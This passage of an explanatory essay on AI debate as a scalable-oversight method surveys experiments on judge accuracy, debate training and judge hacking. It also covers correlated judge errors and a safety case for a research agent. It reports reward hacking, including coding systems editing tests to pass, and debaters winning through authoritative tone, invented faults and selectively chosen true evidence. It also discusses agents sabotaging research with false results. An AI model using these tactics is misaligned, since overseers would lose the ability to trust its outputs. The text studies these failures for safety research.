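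The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already from their training, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could lower it. To create mistakes for debate to correct, the researchers instructed models to adopt the right or the wrong general belief. When given a wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% accuracy before the debates to 8.1% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to know whether these results apply to real errors, because the instructions told the judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. The researchers may therefore have measured how each model resolves conflicting instructions.

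Panels of model judges did not solve the problem. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also had different invented personalities, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

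### From two-choice questions to proofs

The table brings the main results together. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| Study | Task | Judges and sample | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Questions about a visible story | 194 crowd workers | 72–74% with quotations only | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Questions about a visible story | 16 selected freelancers | 74.8% with quotations only | 72.2% |
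| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Questions about a hidden story | People; 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 74% after consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Questions about a hidden story | People; 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 80% after consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Questions about a hidden story | 21 selected people | 60% with no help, 78% after consultancy | 88% |
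| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Questions about a hidden story | Language models; 400 questions in the larger set | 48% with no help, 54% after consultancy | 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, code, logic, images and hidden stories | Weaker language models | Consultancy, and the judge answering alone | Better than consultancy; mixed against answering alone when nothing was hidden |
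| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | People with different prior beliefs | 61.4% before consultancy, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Elasky and colleagues | 976 coding problems and 120 puzzles, with the answer visible | Five pairs of language models | Proposer with no critic | Macro-F1 7 to 16 points higher in three pairs, no gain in two |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | True and false statements about technology | 92 people in debate, 80 in consultancy | 51.3% before consultancy, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |
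| Carro and colleagues, model judges | True and false statements about technology | Eight language models | Each model's own accuracy before the debate | From a gain of 6 points to a loss of 25, without assigned beliefs |

In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is known to be right. Refereeing a proof is harder because there is only one proof, which may or may not contain a flaw. The code and puzzle experiments are the most similar to refereeing because the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, but a test program or a finished grid still shows which debater was right. Elasky and colleagues ran only pilot debates on mathematics and graded them by the final answer, which can be correct even when the reasoning is wrong.

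The arguments were also short. Khan and colleagues limited each full transcript to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each debate to 600. A 600-word debate is unlikely to contain a flaw that neither side can find.

The experiments also don't measure how reliably a judge answers one small final question, which the theory depends on. The judges read the whole exchange and decided which side seemed more convincing, so a score of 88% on stories doesn't show how often the same person would be right about a single disputed inference in a proof.

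Judges' confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. In the human debates at New York University, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, whereas the physics debates often required 99% confidence in a single claim.

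## Does training on debate reward truth or persuasion?

In most experiments so far, the judge's verdict did not affect how the debaters argued in later debates. In training, an algorithm uses the verdicts to adjust the model after each batch of debates, making the winning behaviour more likely.

A judge that does well on fixed debates may do badly in training. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary solutions, and most of its mistakes are approving wrong solutions that sound confident. Training rewards the model for sounding confident, so the model does it more often, and the judge sees more and more of the cases it gets wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit regular errors in the reward instead of doing the task. For example, Li and colleagues describe coding systems that edit tests so that they always pass. When the reward is a judge's verdict,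 reward hacking becomes judge hacking, where the model wins by exploiting the judge's regular mistakes instead of being right.

### Early results with small models

The first attempt to train debaters for this purpose, which Ansh Radhakrishnan reported for Anthropic in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported a small improvement a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about stories the judge could not see. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each to see which left the judge more confident in the model's side. They then trained the model to make that version more likely. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier verdicts, stayed the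 same throughout.

The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate when judging them.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The researchers also tested the arguments on a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The debaters that did best with the first judge also did best with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on the first judge in particular.

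The judge was just as accurate when each side gave a single speech and nobody could reply, so rebuttals don't explain debate's advantage. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the opponent matters mainly during training, because an empty tactic is less likely to win when the judge also sees a better-supported case.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The debaters in that experiment argued for assigned answers, but a developer who wants a model to give correct answers has to let it choose its own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let much larger models choose their own answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's rewards.

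The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with numerical answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed throughout training. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it, as a new model might surpass the older one supervising it. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

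They tested three formats:

- Alice writes a solution, and the judge rules on it.
- Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge rules.
- Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge rules.

Alice and Bob were the same model with different instructions. Both could reason privately before writing the text that the judge and the other player saw. For each exchange, the judge gave eight separate verdicts. If a fraction r of them favoured Alice, she received a reward of r and Bob received 1 − r, so six verdicts for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

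To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the same numbers for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. In this invented example, Alice writes 1,000 solutions at each of two stages of training, and 700 are right each time.

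| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved, out of 700 | 630 | 690 |
| Wrong solutions approved, out of 300 | 90 | 240 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Alice's reward has risen by 0.21, although she solves no more problems than before. A developer who doesn't have the true answers would see only the rising reward and might mistake it for progress.

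Something similar happened when Alice trained without an opponent. Her reward kept rising, but the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She came to rely on an authoritative tone, unjustified shortcuts and remarks aimed at the judge. One of these tricks appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge also became less careful, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

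With Bob's critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without an opponent | 72.6% | Declines |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the lack of a later decline. A developer needs an answer key to find the peak in accuracy and stop training there. On a task without one, the accuracy that matters is whatever the model has when training happens to stop.

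The evidence that debate reaches a higher peak comes from four training runs with debate and three without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

Slower learning, rather than debate, may explain why accuracy held. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. A model that learns more slowly will also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning probably doesn't fully explain the result, since accuracy with debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed there. A run without an opponent at the same low learning rate would help separate the effect of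 debate from that of slower learning.

Rewards had more influence than instructions. In most runs, the researchers told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because conceding earned him nothing. In another test, they told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than usual, but she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak. This is encouraging, although Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt may be much easier to train away than a dishonest habit a model has learned.

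### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice earns close to zero for right and wrong solutions alike, so the rewards no longer favour the right ones.

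The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for going over. Bob could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

Some true objections don't fit within the length limit, however. A critic can point out in one sentence that step 700 of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero. But to show that a cited theorem doesn't apply, the critic may first have to explain two definitions that are new to the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit stops the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, so the judge may miss the flaws it most needs help finding.

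A word limit also addresses only the judge's bias toward length. Under the limit, Bob still pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used exaggerated, emphatic language. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will by default teach the players to hack the judge, unless the developer restricts them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very concerned about how Bob behaves, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case he can whatever the truth, and they accept that Bob may lie. But Alice and Bob share weights, so the model that later answers users has also practised bluffing. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

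### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Alice's solutions improved even as the judge got worse, because she learns from differences between rewards. If right solutions win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, she still does better by being right. Training with a biased judge can therefore keep improving her mathematics until that difference disappears. But the same judge would be little use for checking a particular proof, because it would reject most correct ones.

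The teams give different reasons for the hacking. Kenton and colleagues blame the choice of task, because the model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve nearly all of the problems before training, and the judge could already grade them well. They think this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In their view, the model had little left to learn except persuasion. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, and always let the critic speak last. They expected similar behaviour with other models and tasks.

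The Google DeepMind results support parts of both accounts. In the format with one critique, Bob also had the last word and gained from every rejection, yet the judge stayed reliable when there was a word limit, so those two rules don't always ruin training. Without the limit, Bob hacked the judge much as Wells and colleagues would have predicted.

A further test by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the last word matters when the judge is weak. They stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob, less reliable after a critique alone, and least reliable with no opponent. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge. But the debaters' tactics were worse than before. Bob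 often invented faults, and Alice's replies became more heated.

Both experiments are too small to settle the question, and Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single random seed. Carro and colleagues, who cite the two together, call debate training promising but say that preventing judge exploitation is an open challenge.

More elaborate debate rules don't guarantee better learning either. Guan and Hou tried to train small models on prover-estimator debate and failed, even though they updated the estimator five times for each update to the prover, broadly as the theory recommends.

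### Does the critic itself need training?

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training. These critics worked no better than having no opponent, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. But Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic was usually enough.

Their experiment imitated training without changing any model. They used best-of-N, the method by which Khan and colleagues had made debaters more persuasive, and kept whichever of N answers the judge rated highest. A larger N puts more pressure on the judge, as longer training would. Gould and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, the ideal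 they were approximating is the solution that survives its strongest critique:

choose a to maximise min over c of J(a, c)

The main experiment covered 28 questions drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and Lean proofs. On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference overall.

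According to a follow-up comment on the experiment, extra critiques helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them. Picking out the single most damaging critique added little in most settings. If that holds more widely, a developer might get better results by showing the judge several ordinary critiques than by training one very strong critic.

The results for Lean were less favourable. The judge had to predict, without running Lean, whether it would accept a proof. A rebuttal round made the chosen proofs less accurate, and letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate. The task is artificial, since Lean can check the proofs itself, but it is the closest of the three tasks to refereeing.

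The disagreement over untrained critics may come from a limitation of best-of-N, which selects answers separately for each question and so cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one problem and uses on the others. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap stayed small when the judge's verdicts were the reward. The researchers infer that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Best-of-N may therefore miss the kind of hacking that a trained critic would be most useful against and most likely to learn.

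Training a critic to be honest is also hard because it can recognize the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because its verdicts were too erratic or because it rarely changed them.

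### Right answers and valid proofs

The Google DeepMind judge ruled on whether Alice's final answer was correct, not on whether her reasoning was valid. Under the rules of the experiment, a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes should win, because the answer is correct even though the method is invalid. The instructions made one exception, for solutions that relied on an advanced published result without proving it.

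The peak accuracy of 74.7% is therefore the share of problems with a correct final answer, and the share with sound reasoning could be lower. This may not matter much for a competition problem, but in a proof the reasoning is all there is to assess, because the theorem is known from the start.

The rule made the judge's task harder than refereeing in one respect. A proof fails if Bob shows that one of its steps fails, but a competition solution with a failed step may still reach the right answer, so the judge has to solve the problem independently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the advantage debate has in theory, where the judge needs to settle only one small point. Debate training might therefore work better for proofs than these results suggest. To test this, researchers would need a reliable way to grade proofs, which is much harder than comparing numbers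 with an answer key.

A transcript from Arcadia Alignment shows how a judge can reward the right side for a bad argument. The proposed program uses an incorrect formula for a random walk on a tree. In the smallest interesting case, a walker starts at a central point with two neighbours and moves at random until it has visited both. The formula gives an average of 6 moves. One critic also calculated 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A second critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true average is 5, because the first move always reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes 4 more moves on average. The verdict was right, so using it as a training reward would have pushed the solver in the right direction,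 but a referee who relied on the same critique would have accepted a false calculation while rejecting the bad formula.

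## What if the judge's own mistakes follow a pattern?

A referee who misreads an inequality late at night makes a random error. Another referee, or the same one the next morning, would probably read it correctly. A referee who accepts any lemma with a citation makes a systematic error, and will repeat it whenever a proof includes a plausible reference. Repeating the judgment or taking a vote reduces random error, but a vote can't correct a systematic error that most of the judges share, and it can make the verdict worse.

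Debaters who train against one judge also tend to find its systematic errors, as they did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

### A vote of seven judges

Suppose seven judges read the same debate and vote. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least four of them are, and the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven right votes add up to

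0.29 + 0.26 + 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.71

Now suppose the question misleads most people, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time. The same calculation gives the majority a 29% chance of being right. Larger panels widen the gap:

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
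| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| Any number, all making the same mistakes | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the judges' errors are fully correlated. All seven are right or wrong together, so the other six votes add no information beyond the first.

Real panels lie somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies on a panel of K judges, where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

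variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

By this measure, K judges are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two. The study also formed all ten possible three-member juries from its five best model judges and had them rule on whether answers were correct. The juries scored between 88.8% and 89.6%. Because the top judges shared most of their mistakes, the best jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, and it cost three times as much to run.

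Voting can raise judges' average accuracy while making them less accurate on misleading questions. If judges are right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of seven judges raises that average to 71%, just as it did when every question was equally hard, but lowers accuracy on the misleading fifth from 20% to 3%. A debater who can influence which question the judge finally answers will try to make it one of the misleading ones.

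The same problem affects arguments that rely on several pieces of evidence. Extra evidence helps little if the judge makes the same mistake about all of it, for instance by trusting every study from a famous university. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which examines plans to have AI systems do safety research, predicts that AI outputs will be more correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training. The paper says debate may not work for such research because it has no good way yet to combine correlated evidence.

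### Would the full argument be safe?

Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation. Instead of following one line of argument, somebody could in principle follow all of them, put every final question to a person and combine the answers. He then splits the safety of debate into two questions:

1. Would that full process be safe, and would it stay safe if some details of it changed slightly?
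2. Does training for debate produce the full process, or one of its slightly changed versions?

Suppose a health service wants to know whether to offer a drug, and the full argument ends in thousands of small questions about risks and benefits. Many people find "halves the risk of a stroke" more impressive than "lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000", although both may describe the same result. If most of the questions use the first wording, the full process will overrate the drug, even if the judges have unlimited time for every answer. Perfectly trained debaters would reproduce the same bad advice. Irving points out that human bias can make the full process unsafe however well the debaters are trained.

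Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for debate rules that tolerate some bias. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some collection, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the collection for rejection, and whenever a person answers one of the marked questions during the debate, Bob may replace that answer with any answer he likes.

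If Alice's false claim would win only because people get certain questions wrong, Bob can put those questions under his rule and correct the answers. He can also sabotage a true claim by replacing right answers with wrong ones. So with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' abilities are limited.

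The guarantee depends heavily on which questions the fraction is measured on. Suppose people answer 99% of a million ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters might steer every debate towards the 10,000 questions that people get wrong. People would then be wrong about everything they were asked, even though the 99% figure was accurate. The developer could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually send to people. Those questions are easy to record, but somebody still has to establish that people answer them well.

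In practice, Bob's rule covers too many questions for him to write it out. Irving suggests asking a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, whether to reject a given question. The developer can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to foresee much of the debate, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. He also suspected that Bob might have too much power. All the questions that bear on one hard problem may be a tiny fraction of the whole collection, so Bob could replace every answer that matters to Alice. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers to compare against, or a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower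 it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". The second method would set ε just below the level at which the system stops making progress, and people may make more mistakes than that allows.

### Would a more varied jury help?

Systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and juries with varied members might reduce the risk, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). In a debate that narrows step by step, the dishonest debater only has to reach one question that the judge gets wrong.

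An idealised example illustrates the case for variety. Each judge has a blind spot covering a random 5% of possible final questions. The judge always gets those questions wrong and all the others right. A dishonest debater knows the blind spots and can steer the debate to any one of 20 questions, or any one of 200 in a longer debate.

| Jury | Chance that a reachable question fools the majority (20 questions) | Chance that a reachable question fools the majority (200 questions) |
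|---|---|---|
| One judge | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Three judges with unrelated blind spots | 14% | 77% |
| Seven judges with unrelated blind spots | 0.4% | 4% |
| Seven judges with the same blind spot | 64% | Almost 100% |

A jury whose members err on unrelated questions is therefore a strong defence, much stronger than the rise from 60% to 71% suggests. But the calculation assumes that the members' errors are unrelated, and seven people from different countries and professions may all be inclined to believe the more confident speaker. It is also difficult to choose a jury by its errors. As *SLMJury* notes, assembling the least correlated panel requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and a developer doesn't know that once the system is in use.

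Experiments have not settled the matter. Carro and colleagues found that panels of identical models preserved a mistake that most members shared, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata had predicted. Varied panels benefited from discussion, but the researchers never had them vote without it, which is the case the calculation describes. The debaters also argued for assigned statements and could not search for questions that would fool the jury, so the results show how juries perform on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, however, consider it crucial that a jury is reliable on the worst question a debater can reach.

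### True statements and a correct verdict

A judge can also reach the right verdict but form a slanted view of something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, Rayne Holland and two colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. If the bridge is unsafe, Alice may argue that it is and also want the judge to blame neglected maintenance. She can describe rusted bolts and missed inspections and leave out equally good evidence of a design fault. Everything she says is true, and the judge rightly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but gets a one-sided view of the cause.

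Bob has little reason to object, because his reward depends on the verdict about safety, which the cause of the damage doesn't affect. One rule from the physics debates let a debater challenge true claims that together suggested something false, but only to dispute which answer the claims supported. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may even want the judge to believe the same thing about maintenance.

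Holland and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this for doubly-efficient debate. In the version where Alice estimates how likely a person is to say yes, suppose she adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if a hidden hypothesis is true, and subtracts Δ if it is false. The theorem concerns two quantities:

- Her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself gives a yes, as long as Δ is below 1/(16d). Here d is 150K, rounded up, and K is the earlier measure of how much the procedure amplifies small errors.
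- The information about the hypothesis in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off.

For K = 1, Alice has to keep Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but it suggests that a short debate would reveal very little in this way. The theorem also covers only how much information the transcript contains, not whether the judge notices it or is misled by it. The bridge example is more worrying in practice, because choosing which true evidence to present takes only a few sentences. As evidence that this works, the paper cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

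As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a consistent bias in Alice's estimates over the last W steps. If Alice shifts every estimate in the same direction by at least 1/(d√W), she wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60%. With W = 256, Bob can catch a shift of 1/(16d). Catching a shift half as large takes four times as many steps, and the judge has to do the extra checking. The remedy works only on numerical estimates that are biased in one direction, so it wouldn't stop Alice from talking about rusted bolts and leaving out the design fault.

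### Persuasion with and without a reply

AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

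These results are a strong reason not to let one AI system argue for its own answer before an unaided judge. They are much weaker evidence about debate, because they compare how well different persuaders changed people's minds, whereas a debate judge hears an equally skilled reply.

In a simple model, a judge starts with even odds of reaching the correct verdict, and a skilled debater can triple the odds in favour of either side. An unopposed liar lowers the odds of a correct verdict to 1 to 3, a 25% chance. An equally skilled honest opponent triples them back to even, so the two debaters' skill cancels out, however great it is. If true claims are also easier to defend, and this raises the odds by half, to 3 to 2, the judge will be right 60% of the time.

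An equally persuasive opponent cancels a debater's advantage in skill, but not a judge's bias towards one conclusion. The likely verdict then depends on whether the advantage of arguing for the truth outweighs that bias. If people are inclined to believe the false answer, and this divides the odds of a correct verdict by 2.25, a judge who would otherwise be right 60% of the time will be right only 40% of the time.

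Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI advantage to how quickly the systems supplied large amounts of information. Coached experts matched an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. Debate already limits this advantage when it restricts each side's word count or narrows the dispute to one small claim.

### What could reduce the bias

Training judges is the most direct remedy. If a developer knows that judges trust citations too readily, it can show them proofs with irrelevant citations and tell them afterwards which proofs were wrong. Such training works only for mistakes that somebody has already noticed. Teaching every judge the same checklist may also make their remaining mistakes more alike, which would make voting less useful.

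*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training pushes an AI system's errors towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that many will not resemble human errors. For example, a system might make 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 90. If training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the other 10, 19 mistakes remain and reviewers notice only 9. Their detection rate has fallen from 90% to 47%, although they are as careful as before.

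Another remedy is to restrict the questions that judges have to answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the purpose of scalable oversight is to reduce hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. "Does this theorem assume that the function is continuous?" is a safer question than "Which side understands the theorem better?" A developer could test the judges by having experts study a random sample of final questions from trained debates at length, then comparing the experts' answers with the judges'. If the experts found no errors in 300 answers, the error rate would probably be below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only 5% of the time. The developer would have to repeat the test after further training, since the debaters might have learned to reach different questions. The test would also miss any mistake that the experts share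 with the judges. Every restriction excludes some true claims that nobody can reduce to the permitted questions.

Research on human judgment could show which questions are safe to put to a human judge. Irving wants assumptions about people that are plausible in advance, that experiments can check and that theorists can build into a protocol. One such assumption would be that people are wrong on at most 1% of questions of a precisely defined kind, if psychologists could establish it.

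Such research has to separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of what the judges already know. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols had seemed to succeed. The human evaluators knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results, and this advantage will shrink as models improve.

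Finally, a judge could decline to give a verdict. Carro and colleagues tested a version of this by discarding the verdicts of less confident people after a debate. Accuracy rose from 61.3% across all verdicts to 75.0% among people who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of verdicts were left.

A jury could also abstain unless nearly all its judges agreed. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time and six must agree, the jury reaches a verdict in only 18% of debates, but 89% of those verdicts are right. On a question that misleads people, where each judge is right 40% of the time, the jury also reaches a verdict in 18% of debates, but 89% of those verdicts are wrong. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if there is some other reason to think the question doesn't mislead the judges.

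Letting the judge abstain also changes what debaters learn. If each side gets half the reward when the judge abstains, a debater with a losing case can gain by confusing the judge. If neither side gets anything, an honest debater loses the reward whenever a true claim is too hard to explain.

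## Can debate be relied on for high-stakes decisions?

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on whether anyone can correct it in time. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, used this to distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes settings in *low stakes alignment* (2021). In a low-stakes setting, no small set of decisions can do much harm, so a developer can find the system's errors as they occur and train them away. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions, or even one, can do harm that later training cannot undo. Christiano studied the low-stakes case to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of making sure a model reliably pursues it.

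Suppose a system makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If a system makes 100 decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of error, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. A mistake about which software bug to fix first wastes an afternoon, but a mistaken approval to release genetically modified insects can't be reversed. For a 95% chance of getting all 100 decisions right, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000, and a developer would need about 6,000 test decisions without an error to be confident of a rate that low. If the decisions instead all depend on one assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, the chance of any error is only 1%, but if the assumption is false, all 100 decisions are wrong.

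*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* states the distinction in symbols. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the developer retrains it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most

O(ρk√T + ρεT)

where ε is the error rate that remains after successful training. If the worst decision costs $1,000 and the developer retrains after every 100 decisions, the system can lose at most $100,000 before its first correction. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the first term comes to $100 per decision over a million decisions and $10 per decision over a hundred million. If ε is 1%, the second term stays at $10 per decision, however long the system runs. A developer can budget for that, but not when one decision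 could cost everything at stake.

The same system can be low-stakes for one party and high-stakes for another. If a health service issues a million AI-written prescriptions, one fatal error is a small part of the total, but it kills the patient who receives that prescription. For a system to be low-stakes, its errors must also be discovered quickly. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, the system will have recommended the drug many times before anyone can retrain it.

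### The safety case for a research agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The debate sketch, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would send questions to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent would work there for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and send back something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human work. The developers would then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system would advise researchers but could not run code, and it would need its own safety case covering dangers such as manipulation.

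Buhl and colleagues base the agent's safety case on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers, which is how they define honesty.
3. The system does not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

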